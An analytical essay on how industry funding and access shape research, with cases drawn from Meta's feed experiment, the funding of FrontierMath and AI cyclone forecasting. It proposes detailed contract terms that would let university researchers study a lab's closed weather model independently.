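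Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. For a rough idea of how much this could matter, assume that the changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ratio between the two feeds would have been

$$\frac{1 - 0.409}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.78$$

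The algorithmic feed would then have contained 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. This correction is uncertain because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment and the two datasets defined untrustworthy content differently. The algorithmic feed would probably still have contained less untrustworthy content, but by a much smaller margin than originally reported.

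*Science* published the criticism with an editorial warning that the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. This shows that academics can register every step of an experiment and still get a misleading answer if the company changes the system and they don't account for the change. It doesn't show that Meta made the changes to influence the study. A lab that updated a hosted weather model halfway through a study could mislead academics in the same way.

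Some researchers have since found ways to test social media feeds without a platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen), co-written by one of the Meta project's leaders, discusses one such experiment. Forecasting researchers have long had a similar option, which is to study models with open weights.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The following month, OpenAI used FrontierMath to demonstrate its new model o3 (Fortune, 2025).

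Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the explanation. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

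Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI acknowledged that its agreement would have let it tell them the sponsor was an AI company. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

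OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained o3 on the problems or that the score was too high. But readers who thought the problems were secret from every AI company had no reason to consider either possibility. In interpretability, a lab could similarly pay for a collection of labelled storms that researchers use to score cyclone features. If it also had the labels, it could tune its model or its feature-finding method to them, and a high score would no longer mean much. Readers would lose more trust if they learned of the lab's role only after the results.

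### What is known about forecasting research

In forecasting, readers can often see the company's interest from the author list. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on Google's cyclone model, has mostly Google employees as authors. A competing-interest statement adds little to their listed affiliation. It is more useful for the co-authors from weather services and CIRA, because readers can't tell from a job at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) whether someone has received a grant, credits or consulting fees from Google.

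A competing-interest statement can still miss an important interest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether past funding, collaboration or special access to data counts as a competing interest. A scientist at the NHC who receives no money from Google could still highly value early access to its forecasts, and might not think to declare that access.

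The cyclone paper contains a small, openly explained case of selective reporting. Google's model predicts how far from the centre of a storm the strongest winds are. According to the supplement, internal tests showed significant improvements in these predictions, but the paper omits the results because there were too few observations for firm conclusions. That is a sensible reason to omit them, and also a reason to be cautious about the claimed improvement. Readers can't verify it from the paper, but other researchers can test it now that the weights are public.

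The referees also questioned the paper's framing. One pointed out that the abstract claimed forecasts up to 15 days ahead, although the paper had little evidence beyond five days. The same referee worried that the manuscript made the problem seem solved, which could discourage research and funding in tropical meteorology. The referee was only partly satisfied with the revision. This referee had also independently evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that it predicted storm strength better than existing models did.

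Live forecasts are a strong check on a company's claims because nobody can adjust them after seeing the storm. Public agencies also test AI models by their own standards. In an evaluation from the China Meteorological Administration, Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) found that physics-based models still predicted cyclone strength better than AI models. The AI models consistently underestimated it, though by less than in 2024. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe the same persistent underestimation in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. These findings concern AI weather models as a group, so they don't contradict Google's results for a model it trained specifically on cyclone records.

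Public forecasters have interests of their own. Most of the researchers who wrote the article on the AI correction work at ECMWF, and they were presenting their own remedy for the weakness they described. Still, agencies with different interests can check one another's figures against the same storms. Nath and Palmer (2026) argue in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?* that public agencies need more rigorous tests before they adopt AI models widely.

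There appears to be no documented case of biased interpretability work on a forecasting model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the field is young and hardly anyone has been in a position to detect such bias. The main feature studies of GraphCast used public weights and list no support from Google, so they can't show how company support would have affected the work. In a fair test, several groups, some with company support and some without, would analyse the same model, and someone would count the failed searches each group reported.

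Moller makes a more general argument in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*: a company gains trust by appearing to understand its product, and this affects what its interpretability research emphasises. Moller notes that Anthropic's web page on emotion-related features in one of its Claude models also invites readers to try Claude, but doesn't accuse the company of inventing results. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't compare company papers with independent ones, so it can't show how large the effect is.

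### The case for working with the company

Defenders of partnership can argue that an academic group with no ties to AI labs may spend years explaining GraphCast while forecasters and the public use newer models that work differently. Its findings would be independent but possibly out of date. Despite the criticism of Meta's arrangement, Wagner thought the academics could not have done much of the research any other way.

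A model's engineers also know things that outsiders can easily get wrong. Bucknall and Trager described a mistaken claim about a language model's training that one conversation with the developers could have prevented. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with a company co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on an AI model, after accounting for funding and computing. They suggest that practical know-how may be part of the reason, but acknowledge that companies may tend to join projects that already involve such work. The link wasn't statistically significant outside computer science.

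Partnership could also lead to faster corrections. If a group working with Google learned why a model underestimates some storms, engineers could test the explanation immediately and change the next version. An independent group might have to publish first and hope that someone at the company read the paper. For a model that informs hurricane warnings, a year's delay in fixing an error could matter more than a slightly flattering description of the model's features. This argument is reasonable, but none of the studies above measured how quickly companies act on their partners' findings.

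In the dispute over Facebook's feed, Bagchi and colleagues relied on data that Meta had supplied under a sharing agreement, so their criticism depended on the company's cooperation. But Meta neither funded nor reviewed their work. They could publish an unwelcome result because they had the data and did not need Meta's approval for the paper.

Some of the evidence from other fields applies to forecasting better than the rest. The 27% difference in medicine applies less well, because a drug trial can decide whether a product sells, while a study of cyclone features probably has much less money at stake. The tendency to draw stronger conclusions than the results support is more likely to carry over, since interpretability depends heavily on labels. Meta's exclusive control of its data closely resembles a lab's control of closed weights, but with GraphCast or WeatherNext 2, a sceptical group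 can repeat the experiment.

Forecasting also has a protection that social media research lacks, because forecasts can eventually be checked against the weather. A company would struggle to exaggerate its model's accuracy for long while public agencies scored it. It could much more easily exaggerate how well it understands the model, since weather observations can't show whether a feature inside the model represents convection. A Google grant to study public weights is probably a smaller risk than free access to WeatherNext 3, because other researchers could check the work on the public weights.

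## Writing an agreement that protects the research

A research group that depends on a lab can limit the lab's influence by agreeing on the terms before the first experiment, when neither side knows the results. No public agreement appears to cover interpretability research on a closed weather model. The closest examples come from language model companies, which began bringing outside evaluators onto their premises in late 2026.

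On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports, weeks after both had promised editorial independence, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

The resulting terms vary a good deal. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangements with two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, the research lab that published it, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes those for Apollo Research.

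| Evaluator | Company | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Has to approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Can request redactions, and bars results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

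### The model, the methods and the computing

*Model version.* A lab wants to be free to update or retire its model at any time. The group needs the same weights from its first experiment to its last reply to a referee, partly because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits only one set of weights. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the version tested, and it makes sense to limit the group's findings in the same way.

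The agreement can identify the version by a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file that will almost certainly change if the file does. The lab then keeps that file until a year after the group submits its main paper, but remains free to update its product. Keeping the file takes little storage, since all four networks of WeatherNext 2 fit into about 1.5 GB. If the group's test activations shift and nobody at the lab can explain why, the arrangement has failed.

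Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish results about the company's internal-only models. A weather group that copied this term would need to state that a model counts as released once the public can see its forecasts, even if the weights stay closed. Otherwise, the lab could argue that the model was internal-only and that the group couldn't publish any of its results.

*Permitted methods.* Labs worry that a researcher with broad access could reconstruct the weights or learn about unrelated projects, while researchers worry about needing permission for every new idea. A label such as "grey-box access" won't resolve these concerns, because Charnock and colleagues classify observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box. A group with only grey-box access might find a cyclone feature but be unable to change it to test whether the forecast depends on it.

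A workable clause lists the permitted operations: reading and changing activations at named layers, computing gradients with respect to the inputs, and training sparse autoencoders. It also states that these don't count as reverse engineering under the lab's other terms. The lab can forbid copying the weights and agree to answer requests for anything else within ten working days. Transluce publicly reports which requests OpenAI approves and declines, and a university could do the same. The clause is failing if the lab keeps approving demonstrations but refuses control experiments.

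METR's terms with Anthropic would cause a different problem for an interpretability group. METR's staff can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but they can't see the model's architecture. Such a group needs to know how the layers connect to tell what changing an activation will affect.

If the experiments run on the lab's machines, the lab keeps control of the weights but pays for the hardware. The group needs to know that it won't lose its computing time after an unwelcome result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. It treated a grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never had more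 than partial independence.

The lab can commit a fixed number of GPU-hours when it signs, with a share reserved for controls and referees' requests. The group does everything else on its university's cluster. The arrangement isn't working if the group's jobs wait for weeks behind the lab's own, or if researchers drop controls to save hours.

### Confidential material and publication

*Confidentiality.* A lab has legitimate secrets, such as its weights, unpublished training methods and product plans. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends controlled access to model internals and layered defences against insiders and cyberattacks. But the university has to be able to describe what it studied. A paper about a feature makes little sense if the authors can't reveal which layer contains it or how large that layer is.

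Both sides can agree at the start on a written list of confidential items, which excludes anything already public or that the group learns from public weights. Confidentiality lasts, say, three years for most items, and until release for the weights. Without a list, the lab may be able to use confidentiality to block publication. The Indian Express reports that Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can block almost any paper, for example by adding results to the list after seeing them.

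The lab wants to review the paper before publication so it can check for confidential information or file a patent, while the researchers want to publish on time and keep control of their conclusions. Universities commonly accept a review of 30 to 60 days, extended to about 90 days in total for a patent application. According to Transluce's announcement, OpenAI sees the report in advance, but the announcement doesn't include the length of the review, which a doctoral student with a deadline would need to know.

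Thirty days from receipt is a reasonable limit for the lab's review of a paper, with up to 30 more if the lab needs to file a patent application. The lab has to identify each passage it wants removed and the item on the confidential list that the passage would reveal. It may comment on anything else, but the authors decide what to do about those comments. If the lab doesn't reply in time, the group can submit the paper.

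The agreement also has to cover revisions. If every version restarted a 30-day clock, a paper with an initial draft, two revisions and a final version would spend 120 days in review by the lab. The agreement can instead give the lab five working days to check what is new in each later version.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. A lab might offer a university the same terms on a first project, and the university should refuse them, because the right to approve a paper would let the lab block it. In the United States, a university that accepts a veto can also lose its exemption from export rules, which covers research intended for open publication. A review that only protects the sponsor's confidential information doesn't affect the exemption.

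Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a weather model that underestimates hurricanes, because forecasters are better off knowing about the fault while engineers work on it. The normal 30 days before publication should be enough.

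The clearest sign of a failing review is a request to soften a conclusion that reveals no secret. Legitimate redactions can also do harm. Apollo Research may have to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but it can explain how this limits what readers can check. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, describes this right as an essential part of the agreement, and a university should insist on it too.

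Someone also has to settle disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company independently but is still part of the same organisation. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. For one doctoral project, the parties could name a scientist from a national weather service, who would decide within ten working days whether a passage contains something on the confidential list.

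### Ownership and replication

The lab can argue that an SAE trained on its model's activations is derived from that model. The university can reply that its researchers designed and trained the SAE, and that other groups need it to check the paper. A fair division is for the university to own the SAE and the code, and for the lab to get a free licence to use both. The lab also checks the SAE for leaked weights during the normal publication review. The SAE is tiny compared with the model's weights, so it has little room for a copy of them. The clause has failed if other groups have to request the SAE from the lab after the paper is published.

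In new work inside OpenAI, Goodfire is studying the internals of the company's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. That may be fine for a company providing a service, but if a university had a similar arrangement, the lab's engineers might use its best results immediately while other academics waited a year for the paper.

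*Artefacts for replication.* Other groups would ideally get the weights, but the lab may want to keep them closed for years. In that case, the group can release the SAE, all the analysis code, the exact inputs, and the altered and unaltered forecasts with the paper. If it also releases saved activations for a few storms, outsiders could check whether the cyclone feature follows the storms in the paper, but they couldn't try it on a new one.

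The lab could close part of that gap by running a limited number of experiments for other researchers, perhaps 20 in the first year after publication. It would be better to commit to releasing the weights by a certain date. A good test is whether a referee can get a new result, because if the lab won't run the model on even one more storm, readers have to take the paper's main claim on trust.

### Staff, students and early endings

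*Who may talk to whom.* Labs want to keep engineers from revealing secrets and losing time to interviews. Researchers need to talk to the people who built the model, who may know that an odd feature comes from a quirk in the training data. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others.

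Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters less for interpretability research than for an investigation of how a company makes decisions. If an engineer thinks a feature responds to missing satellite data, the group can test this by removing some data.

For a weather project, the lab could name one contact and let the group question anyone who worked on the model, without a manager present. The contact would have ten working days to confirm or dispute any statement the group wants to quote. If the legal department starts answering every question, the group loses most of the benefit of talking to the engineers.

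Labs also want a say in who joins the project. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who works on theirs and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises this kind of control. A university can accept screening for a short list of reasons, as long as the lab gives its reason in writing. The university should be suspicious if the lab rejects someone who recently published a critical paper.

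An agreement may also restrict where researchers can work. The companies discussed preventing evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. A university could accept a short restriction for someone who has handled the weights, but it shouldn't accept one that covers the whole department or stops a new graduate from taking a job.

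A student's thesis is public and has a deadline, so the lab may fear a leak and the student may fear a delay. The lab can review the thesis once, for 30 days, under the same rules as a paper. If a detail has to stay secret for longer, it can go into an appendix restricted to the examiners for up to a year. The student's main conclusions must make sense without the appendix. The clause should prevent a late reply from the lab from delaying the thesis defence.

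The student's stipend should come from the university or a public funder. At least one thesis chapter should use only models with public weights, so that the student has something to submit whatever the lab does.

A lab may have to end access early after a security breach, or may stop supporting an old model, but a student's research can't stop overnight. Sixty days' notice is a workable minimum, with immediate suspension only for a security problem that the lab documents. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that switch off automatically. These help the lab, but the agreement should then state the date access ends.

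After termination, the group keeps its code, its SAEs and everything it has already exported. It can still publish under the agreed review, and the lab keeps the model long enough for a few final experiments. If a lab gives notice the week after receiving an unfavourable draft, the group should report both dates in the paper, though the timing may be a coincidence.

### Safeguards beyond the contract

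Even with a good contract, researchers still want to stay on good terms with the lab. Several other safeguards can help, though nobody seems to have measured how they affect interpretability research.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Authors can list grants, free computing, early access and job discussions, with dates and amounts. This works badly if journals rely on authors to volunteer the information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, for example, found undisclosed ties in social media research. Disclosure also doesn't remove the ties. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

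Financial ties other than shares also matter. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this standard with Anthropic's relationship with Accenture, which is paid to evaluate Anthropic and also runs a joint business group with it. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A professor in talks to sell a start-up to the lab would have a conflict of interest that a standard list of research grants could miss.

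Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. For an SAE study, the plan would specify the storms, the rule for choosing a feature, the size of each change and the controls. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that reports separate planned tests from later exploration, so researchers can follow up surprises without presenting them as predictions. Gu and Last's convection feature illustrates the need for this, because its benefit disappeared once they stopped choosing each storm's setting after seeing the result. Preregistration can't protect a study from changes to the system being studied, as the researchers in Meta's 2020 election project discovered.

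That project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner. His account helped outsiders judge the work, but it couldn't show whether Meta had withheld something. An observer for a weather project would need to understand SAEs and see the full list of experiments, including the failed ones. Labs have discussed a different kind of observer, a company employee who watches the evaluators to protect trade secrets.

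Replication by a group with no funding from the lab has the best record in forecasting. Gu and Last, working with the Stanford SAE, and Miyawaki and colleagues, testing the heatwave result, both challenged the original interpretations. Neither group needed a company's permission, because the weights were public. With a closed model, an independent group can check the statistics but can't repeat the key experiment.

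Labs can also fund the research through a third party. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A researcher paid from such a fund would have less reason to please any one company. The fund might still avoid projects that all the companies disliked, so the companies shouldn't choose the projects.

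The European Commission selects the scientists for Google's European access programme, but Google still provides the models and the computing credits. Adan and colleagues' results suggest that this arrangement would leave researchers only partly independent. It would be stronger if the third party that selects the researchers also held the money and, ideally, a copy of the model.

### Access by right

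All of these arrangements start with an invitation, which a lab can decline to offer. The law sometimes gives researchers another way to get access.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their funding, data security and independence from commercial interests. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, they also have to show that the access and time they request are necessary and proportionate. The company can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides, so the company doesn't choose which researchers get access.

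Google Search and Google Maps both use WeatherNext 3 and fall under these rules, but the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or public security. A group could argue that a badly wrong storm forecast in Search is such a risk. Even if the regulator agreed, the group would be more likely to get records of the forecasts users saw than the model's activations, so Article 40 is a poor route to a weather model's internals.

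The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't define appropriate access. For most evaluations, it sets a minimum of 20 business days. These provisions cover general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks, which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. GraphCast isn't general-purpose, and it used far less computing. Even if its chips had run at their top speed of 275 trillion operations a second throughout training, the total would have been

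$$21{,}500\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600 \times 2.75 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

or about a 500th of the threshold. A large language model that also forecasts elections could easily exceed it. But the evaluators would be looking for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and the company would normally choose them. An academic who wants to know how the model estimates a candidate's chances gets no right of access from the code.

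Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, welcomes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission deeper access when it evaluates general-purpose models. The Commission could ask for weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's employees have. The rules would set a useful precedent for interpretability, but they wouldn't cover a model that only predicts weather.

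New American laws have similar limits. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations qualify as official AI evaluators, but it doesn't oblige developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual outside audits focused on catastrophic risks.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is easier to adapt. It calls for evaluators to have enough technical access, computing and time, and to control the scope, methods and presentation of results. Adan and colleagues describe open-ended queries as its minimum and access to internals as the ideal, so an interpretability group has to ask for more than the minimum. They also point out that the standard is for assessing evaluators who already have access, and doesn't address who can get or keep it.

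None of the European or American rules above could readily give researchers access to a weather model's internals. AEF-1 could apply to such research, but only if the lab consents. A weather group can attach it to its contract today and report how far the lab met each condition, as Transluce plans to do for its OpenAI pilot.

### A two-year doctoral project

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a closed weather model represents rapidly strengthening cyclones differently from WeatherNext 2. The project runs for two years from 1 March 2027. The university pays the student, and the lab provides access and 2,400 GPU-hours, three times the 800-hour budget for a GraphCast study. At $3 an hour, the GPU time would be worth $7,200. The group would check the GPU-hour estimate during its rehearsal on the open model and adjust it before closed access begins.

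| Date | Work | Access or review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Build and test the experiment on WeatherNext 2 | Public weights, with 800 GPU-hours on the university's cluster |
| 30 June 2027 | Publish the analysis plan | No company review |
| 1 July 2027 | Start work on the closed model | One fixed version, with permission to read and change activations at three layers |
| 30 September 2027 | Finish the first SAE and export it | The lab checks it for leaked weights within ten working days |
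| 1 March 2028 | Send the main paper to the lab | Comments by 31 March; any patent delay ends by 30 April |
| 30 June 2028 | End regular access | The lab keeps the version until 30 April 2029 |
| 1 December 2028 | Send the thesis to the lab | Comments by 31 December |
| 31 January 2029 | Submit the thesis | The lab can't extend the deadline |
| 28 February 2029 | End the project | The group releases its SAEs, code and forecasts |

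The group reserves 200 of the lab's GPU-hours for referees. It runs the closed model on the lab's machines and exports only the sparse autoencoders, summaries and selected forecasts. The lab must supply the input data, since a model that uses satellite images can't run on ERA5 alone. If the lab releases the weights during the project, the group moves the work to its own cluster and no longer needs permission for new experiments on that version.

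Suppose the lab gives notice on 1 October 2027 that it will retire the model. Access ends 60 days later, on 30 November, the last day of month nine. The student already has an SAE and has tested the code on WeatherNext 2, so there is time for one well-designed set of interventions. The group should run the random-direction controls and the tests on storms held back from feature selection before it adds layers or attractive case studies, because it can't run those controls and tests after access ends.

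In December, the student returns to WeatherNext 2 with 15 months left, now mainly to test whether the same cyclone features appear in all four of its networks and whether changing them has the same effect in each. The SAE and altered forecasts from the closed model become a shorter chapter that also states what the group couldn't test. The group would still ask the lab to use the 200 reserved hours for referees' requests. If the lab refused, the paper would report the refusal and make a narrower claim about the closed model, but the chapters based on WeatherNext 2 could go ahead unchanged.
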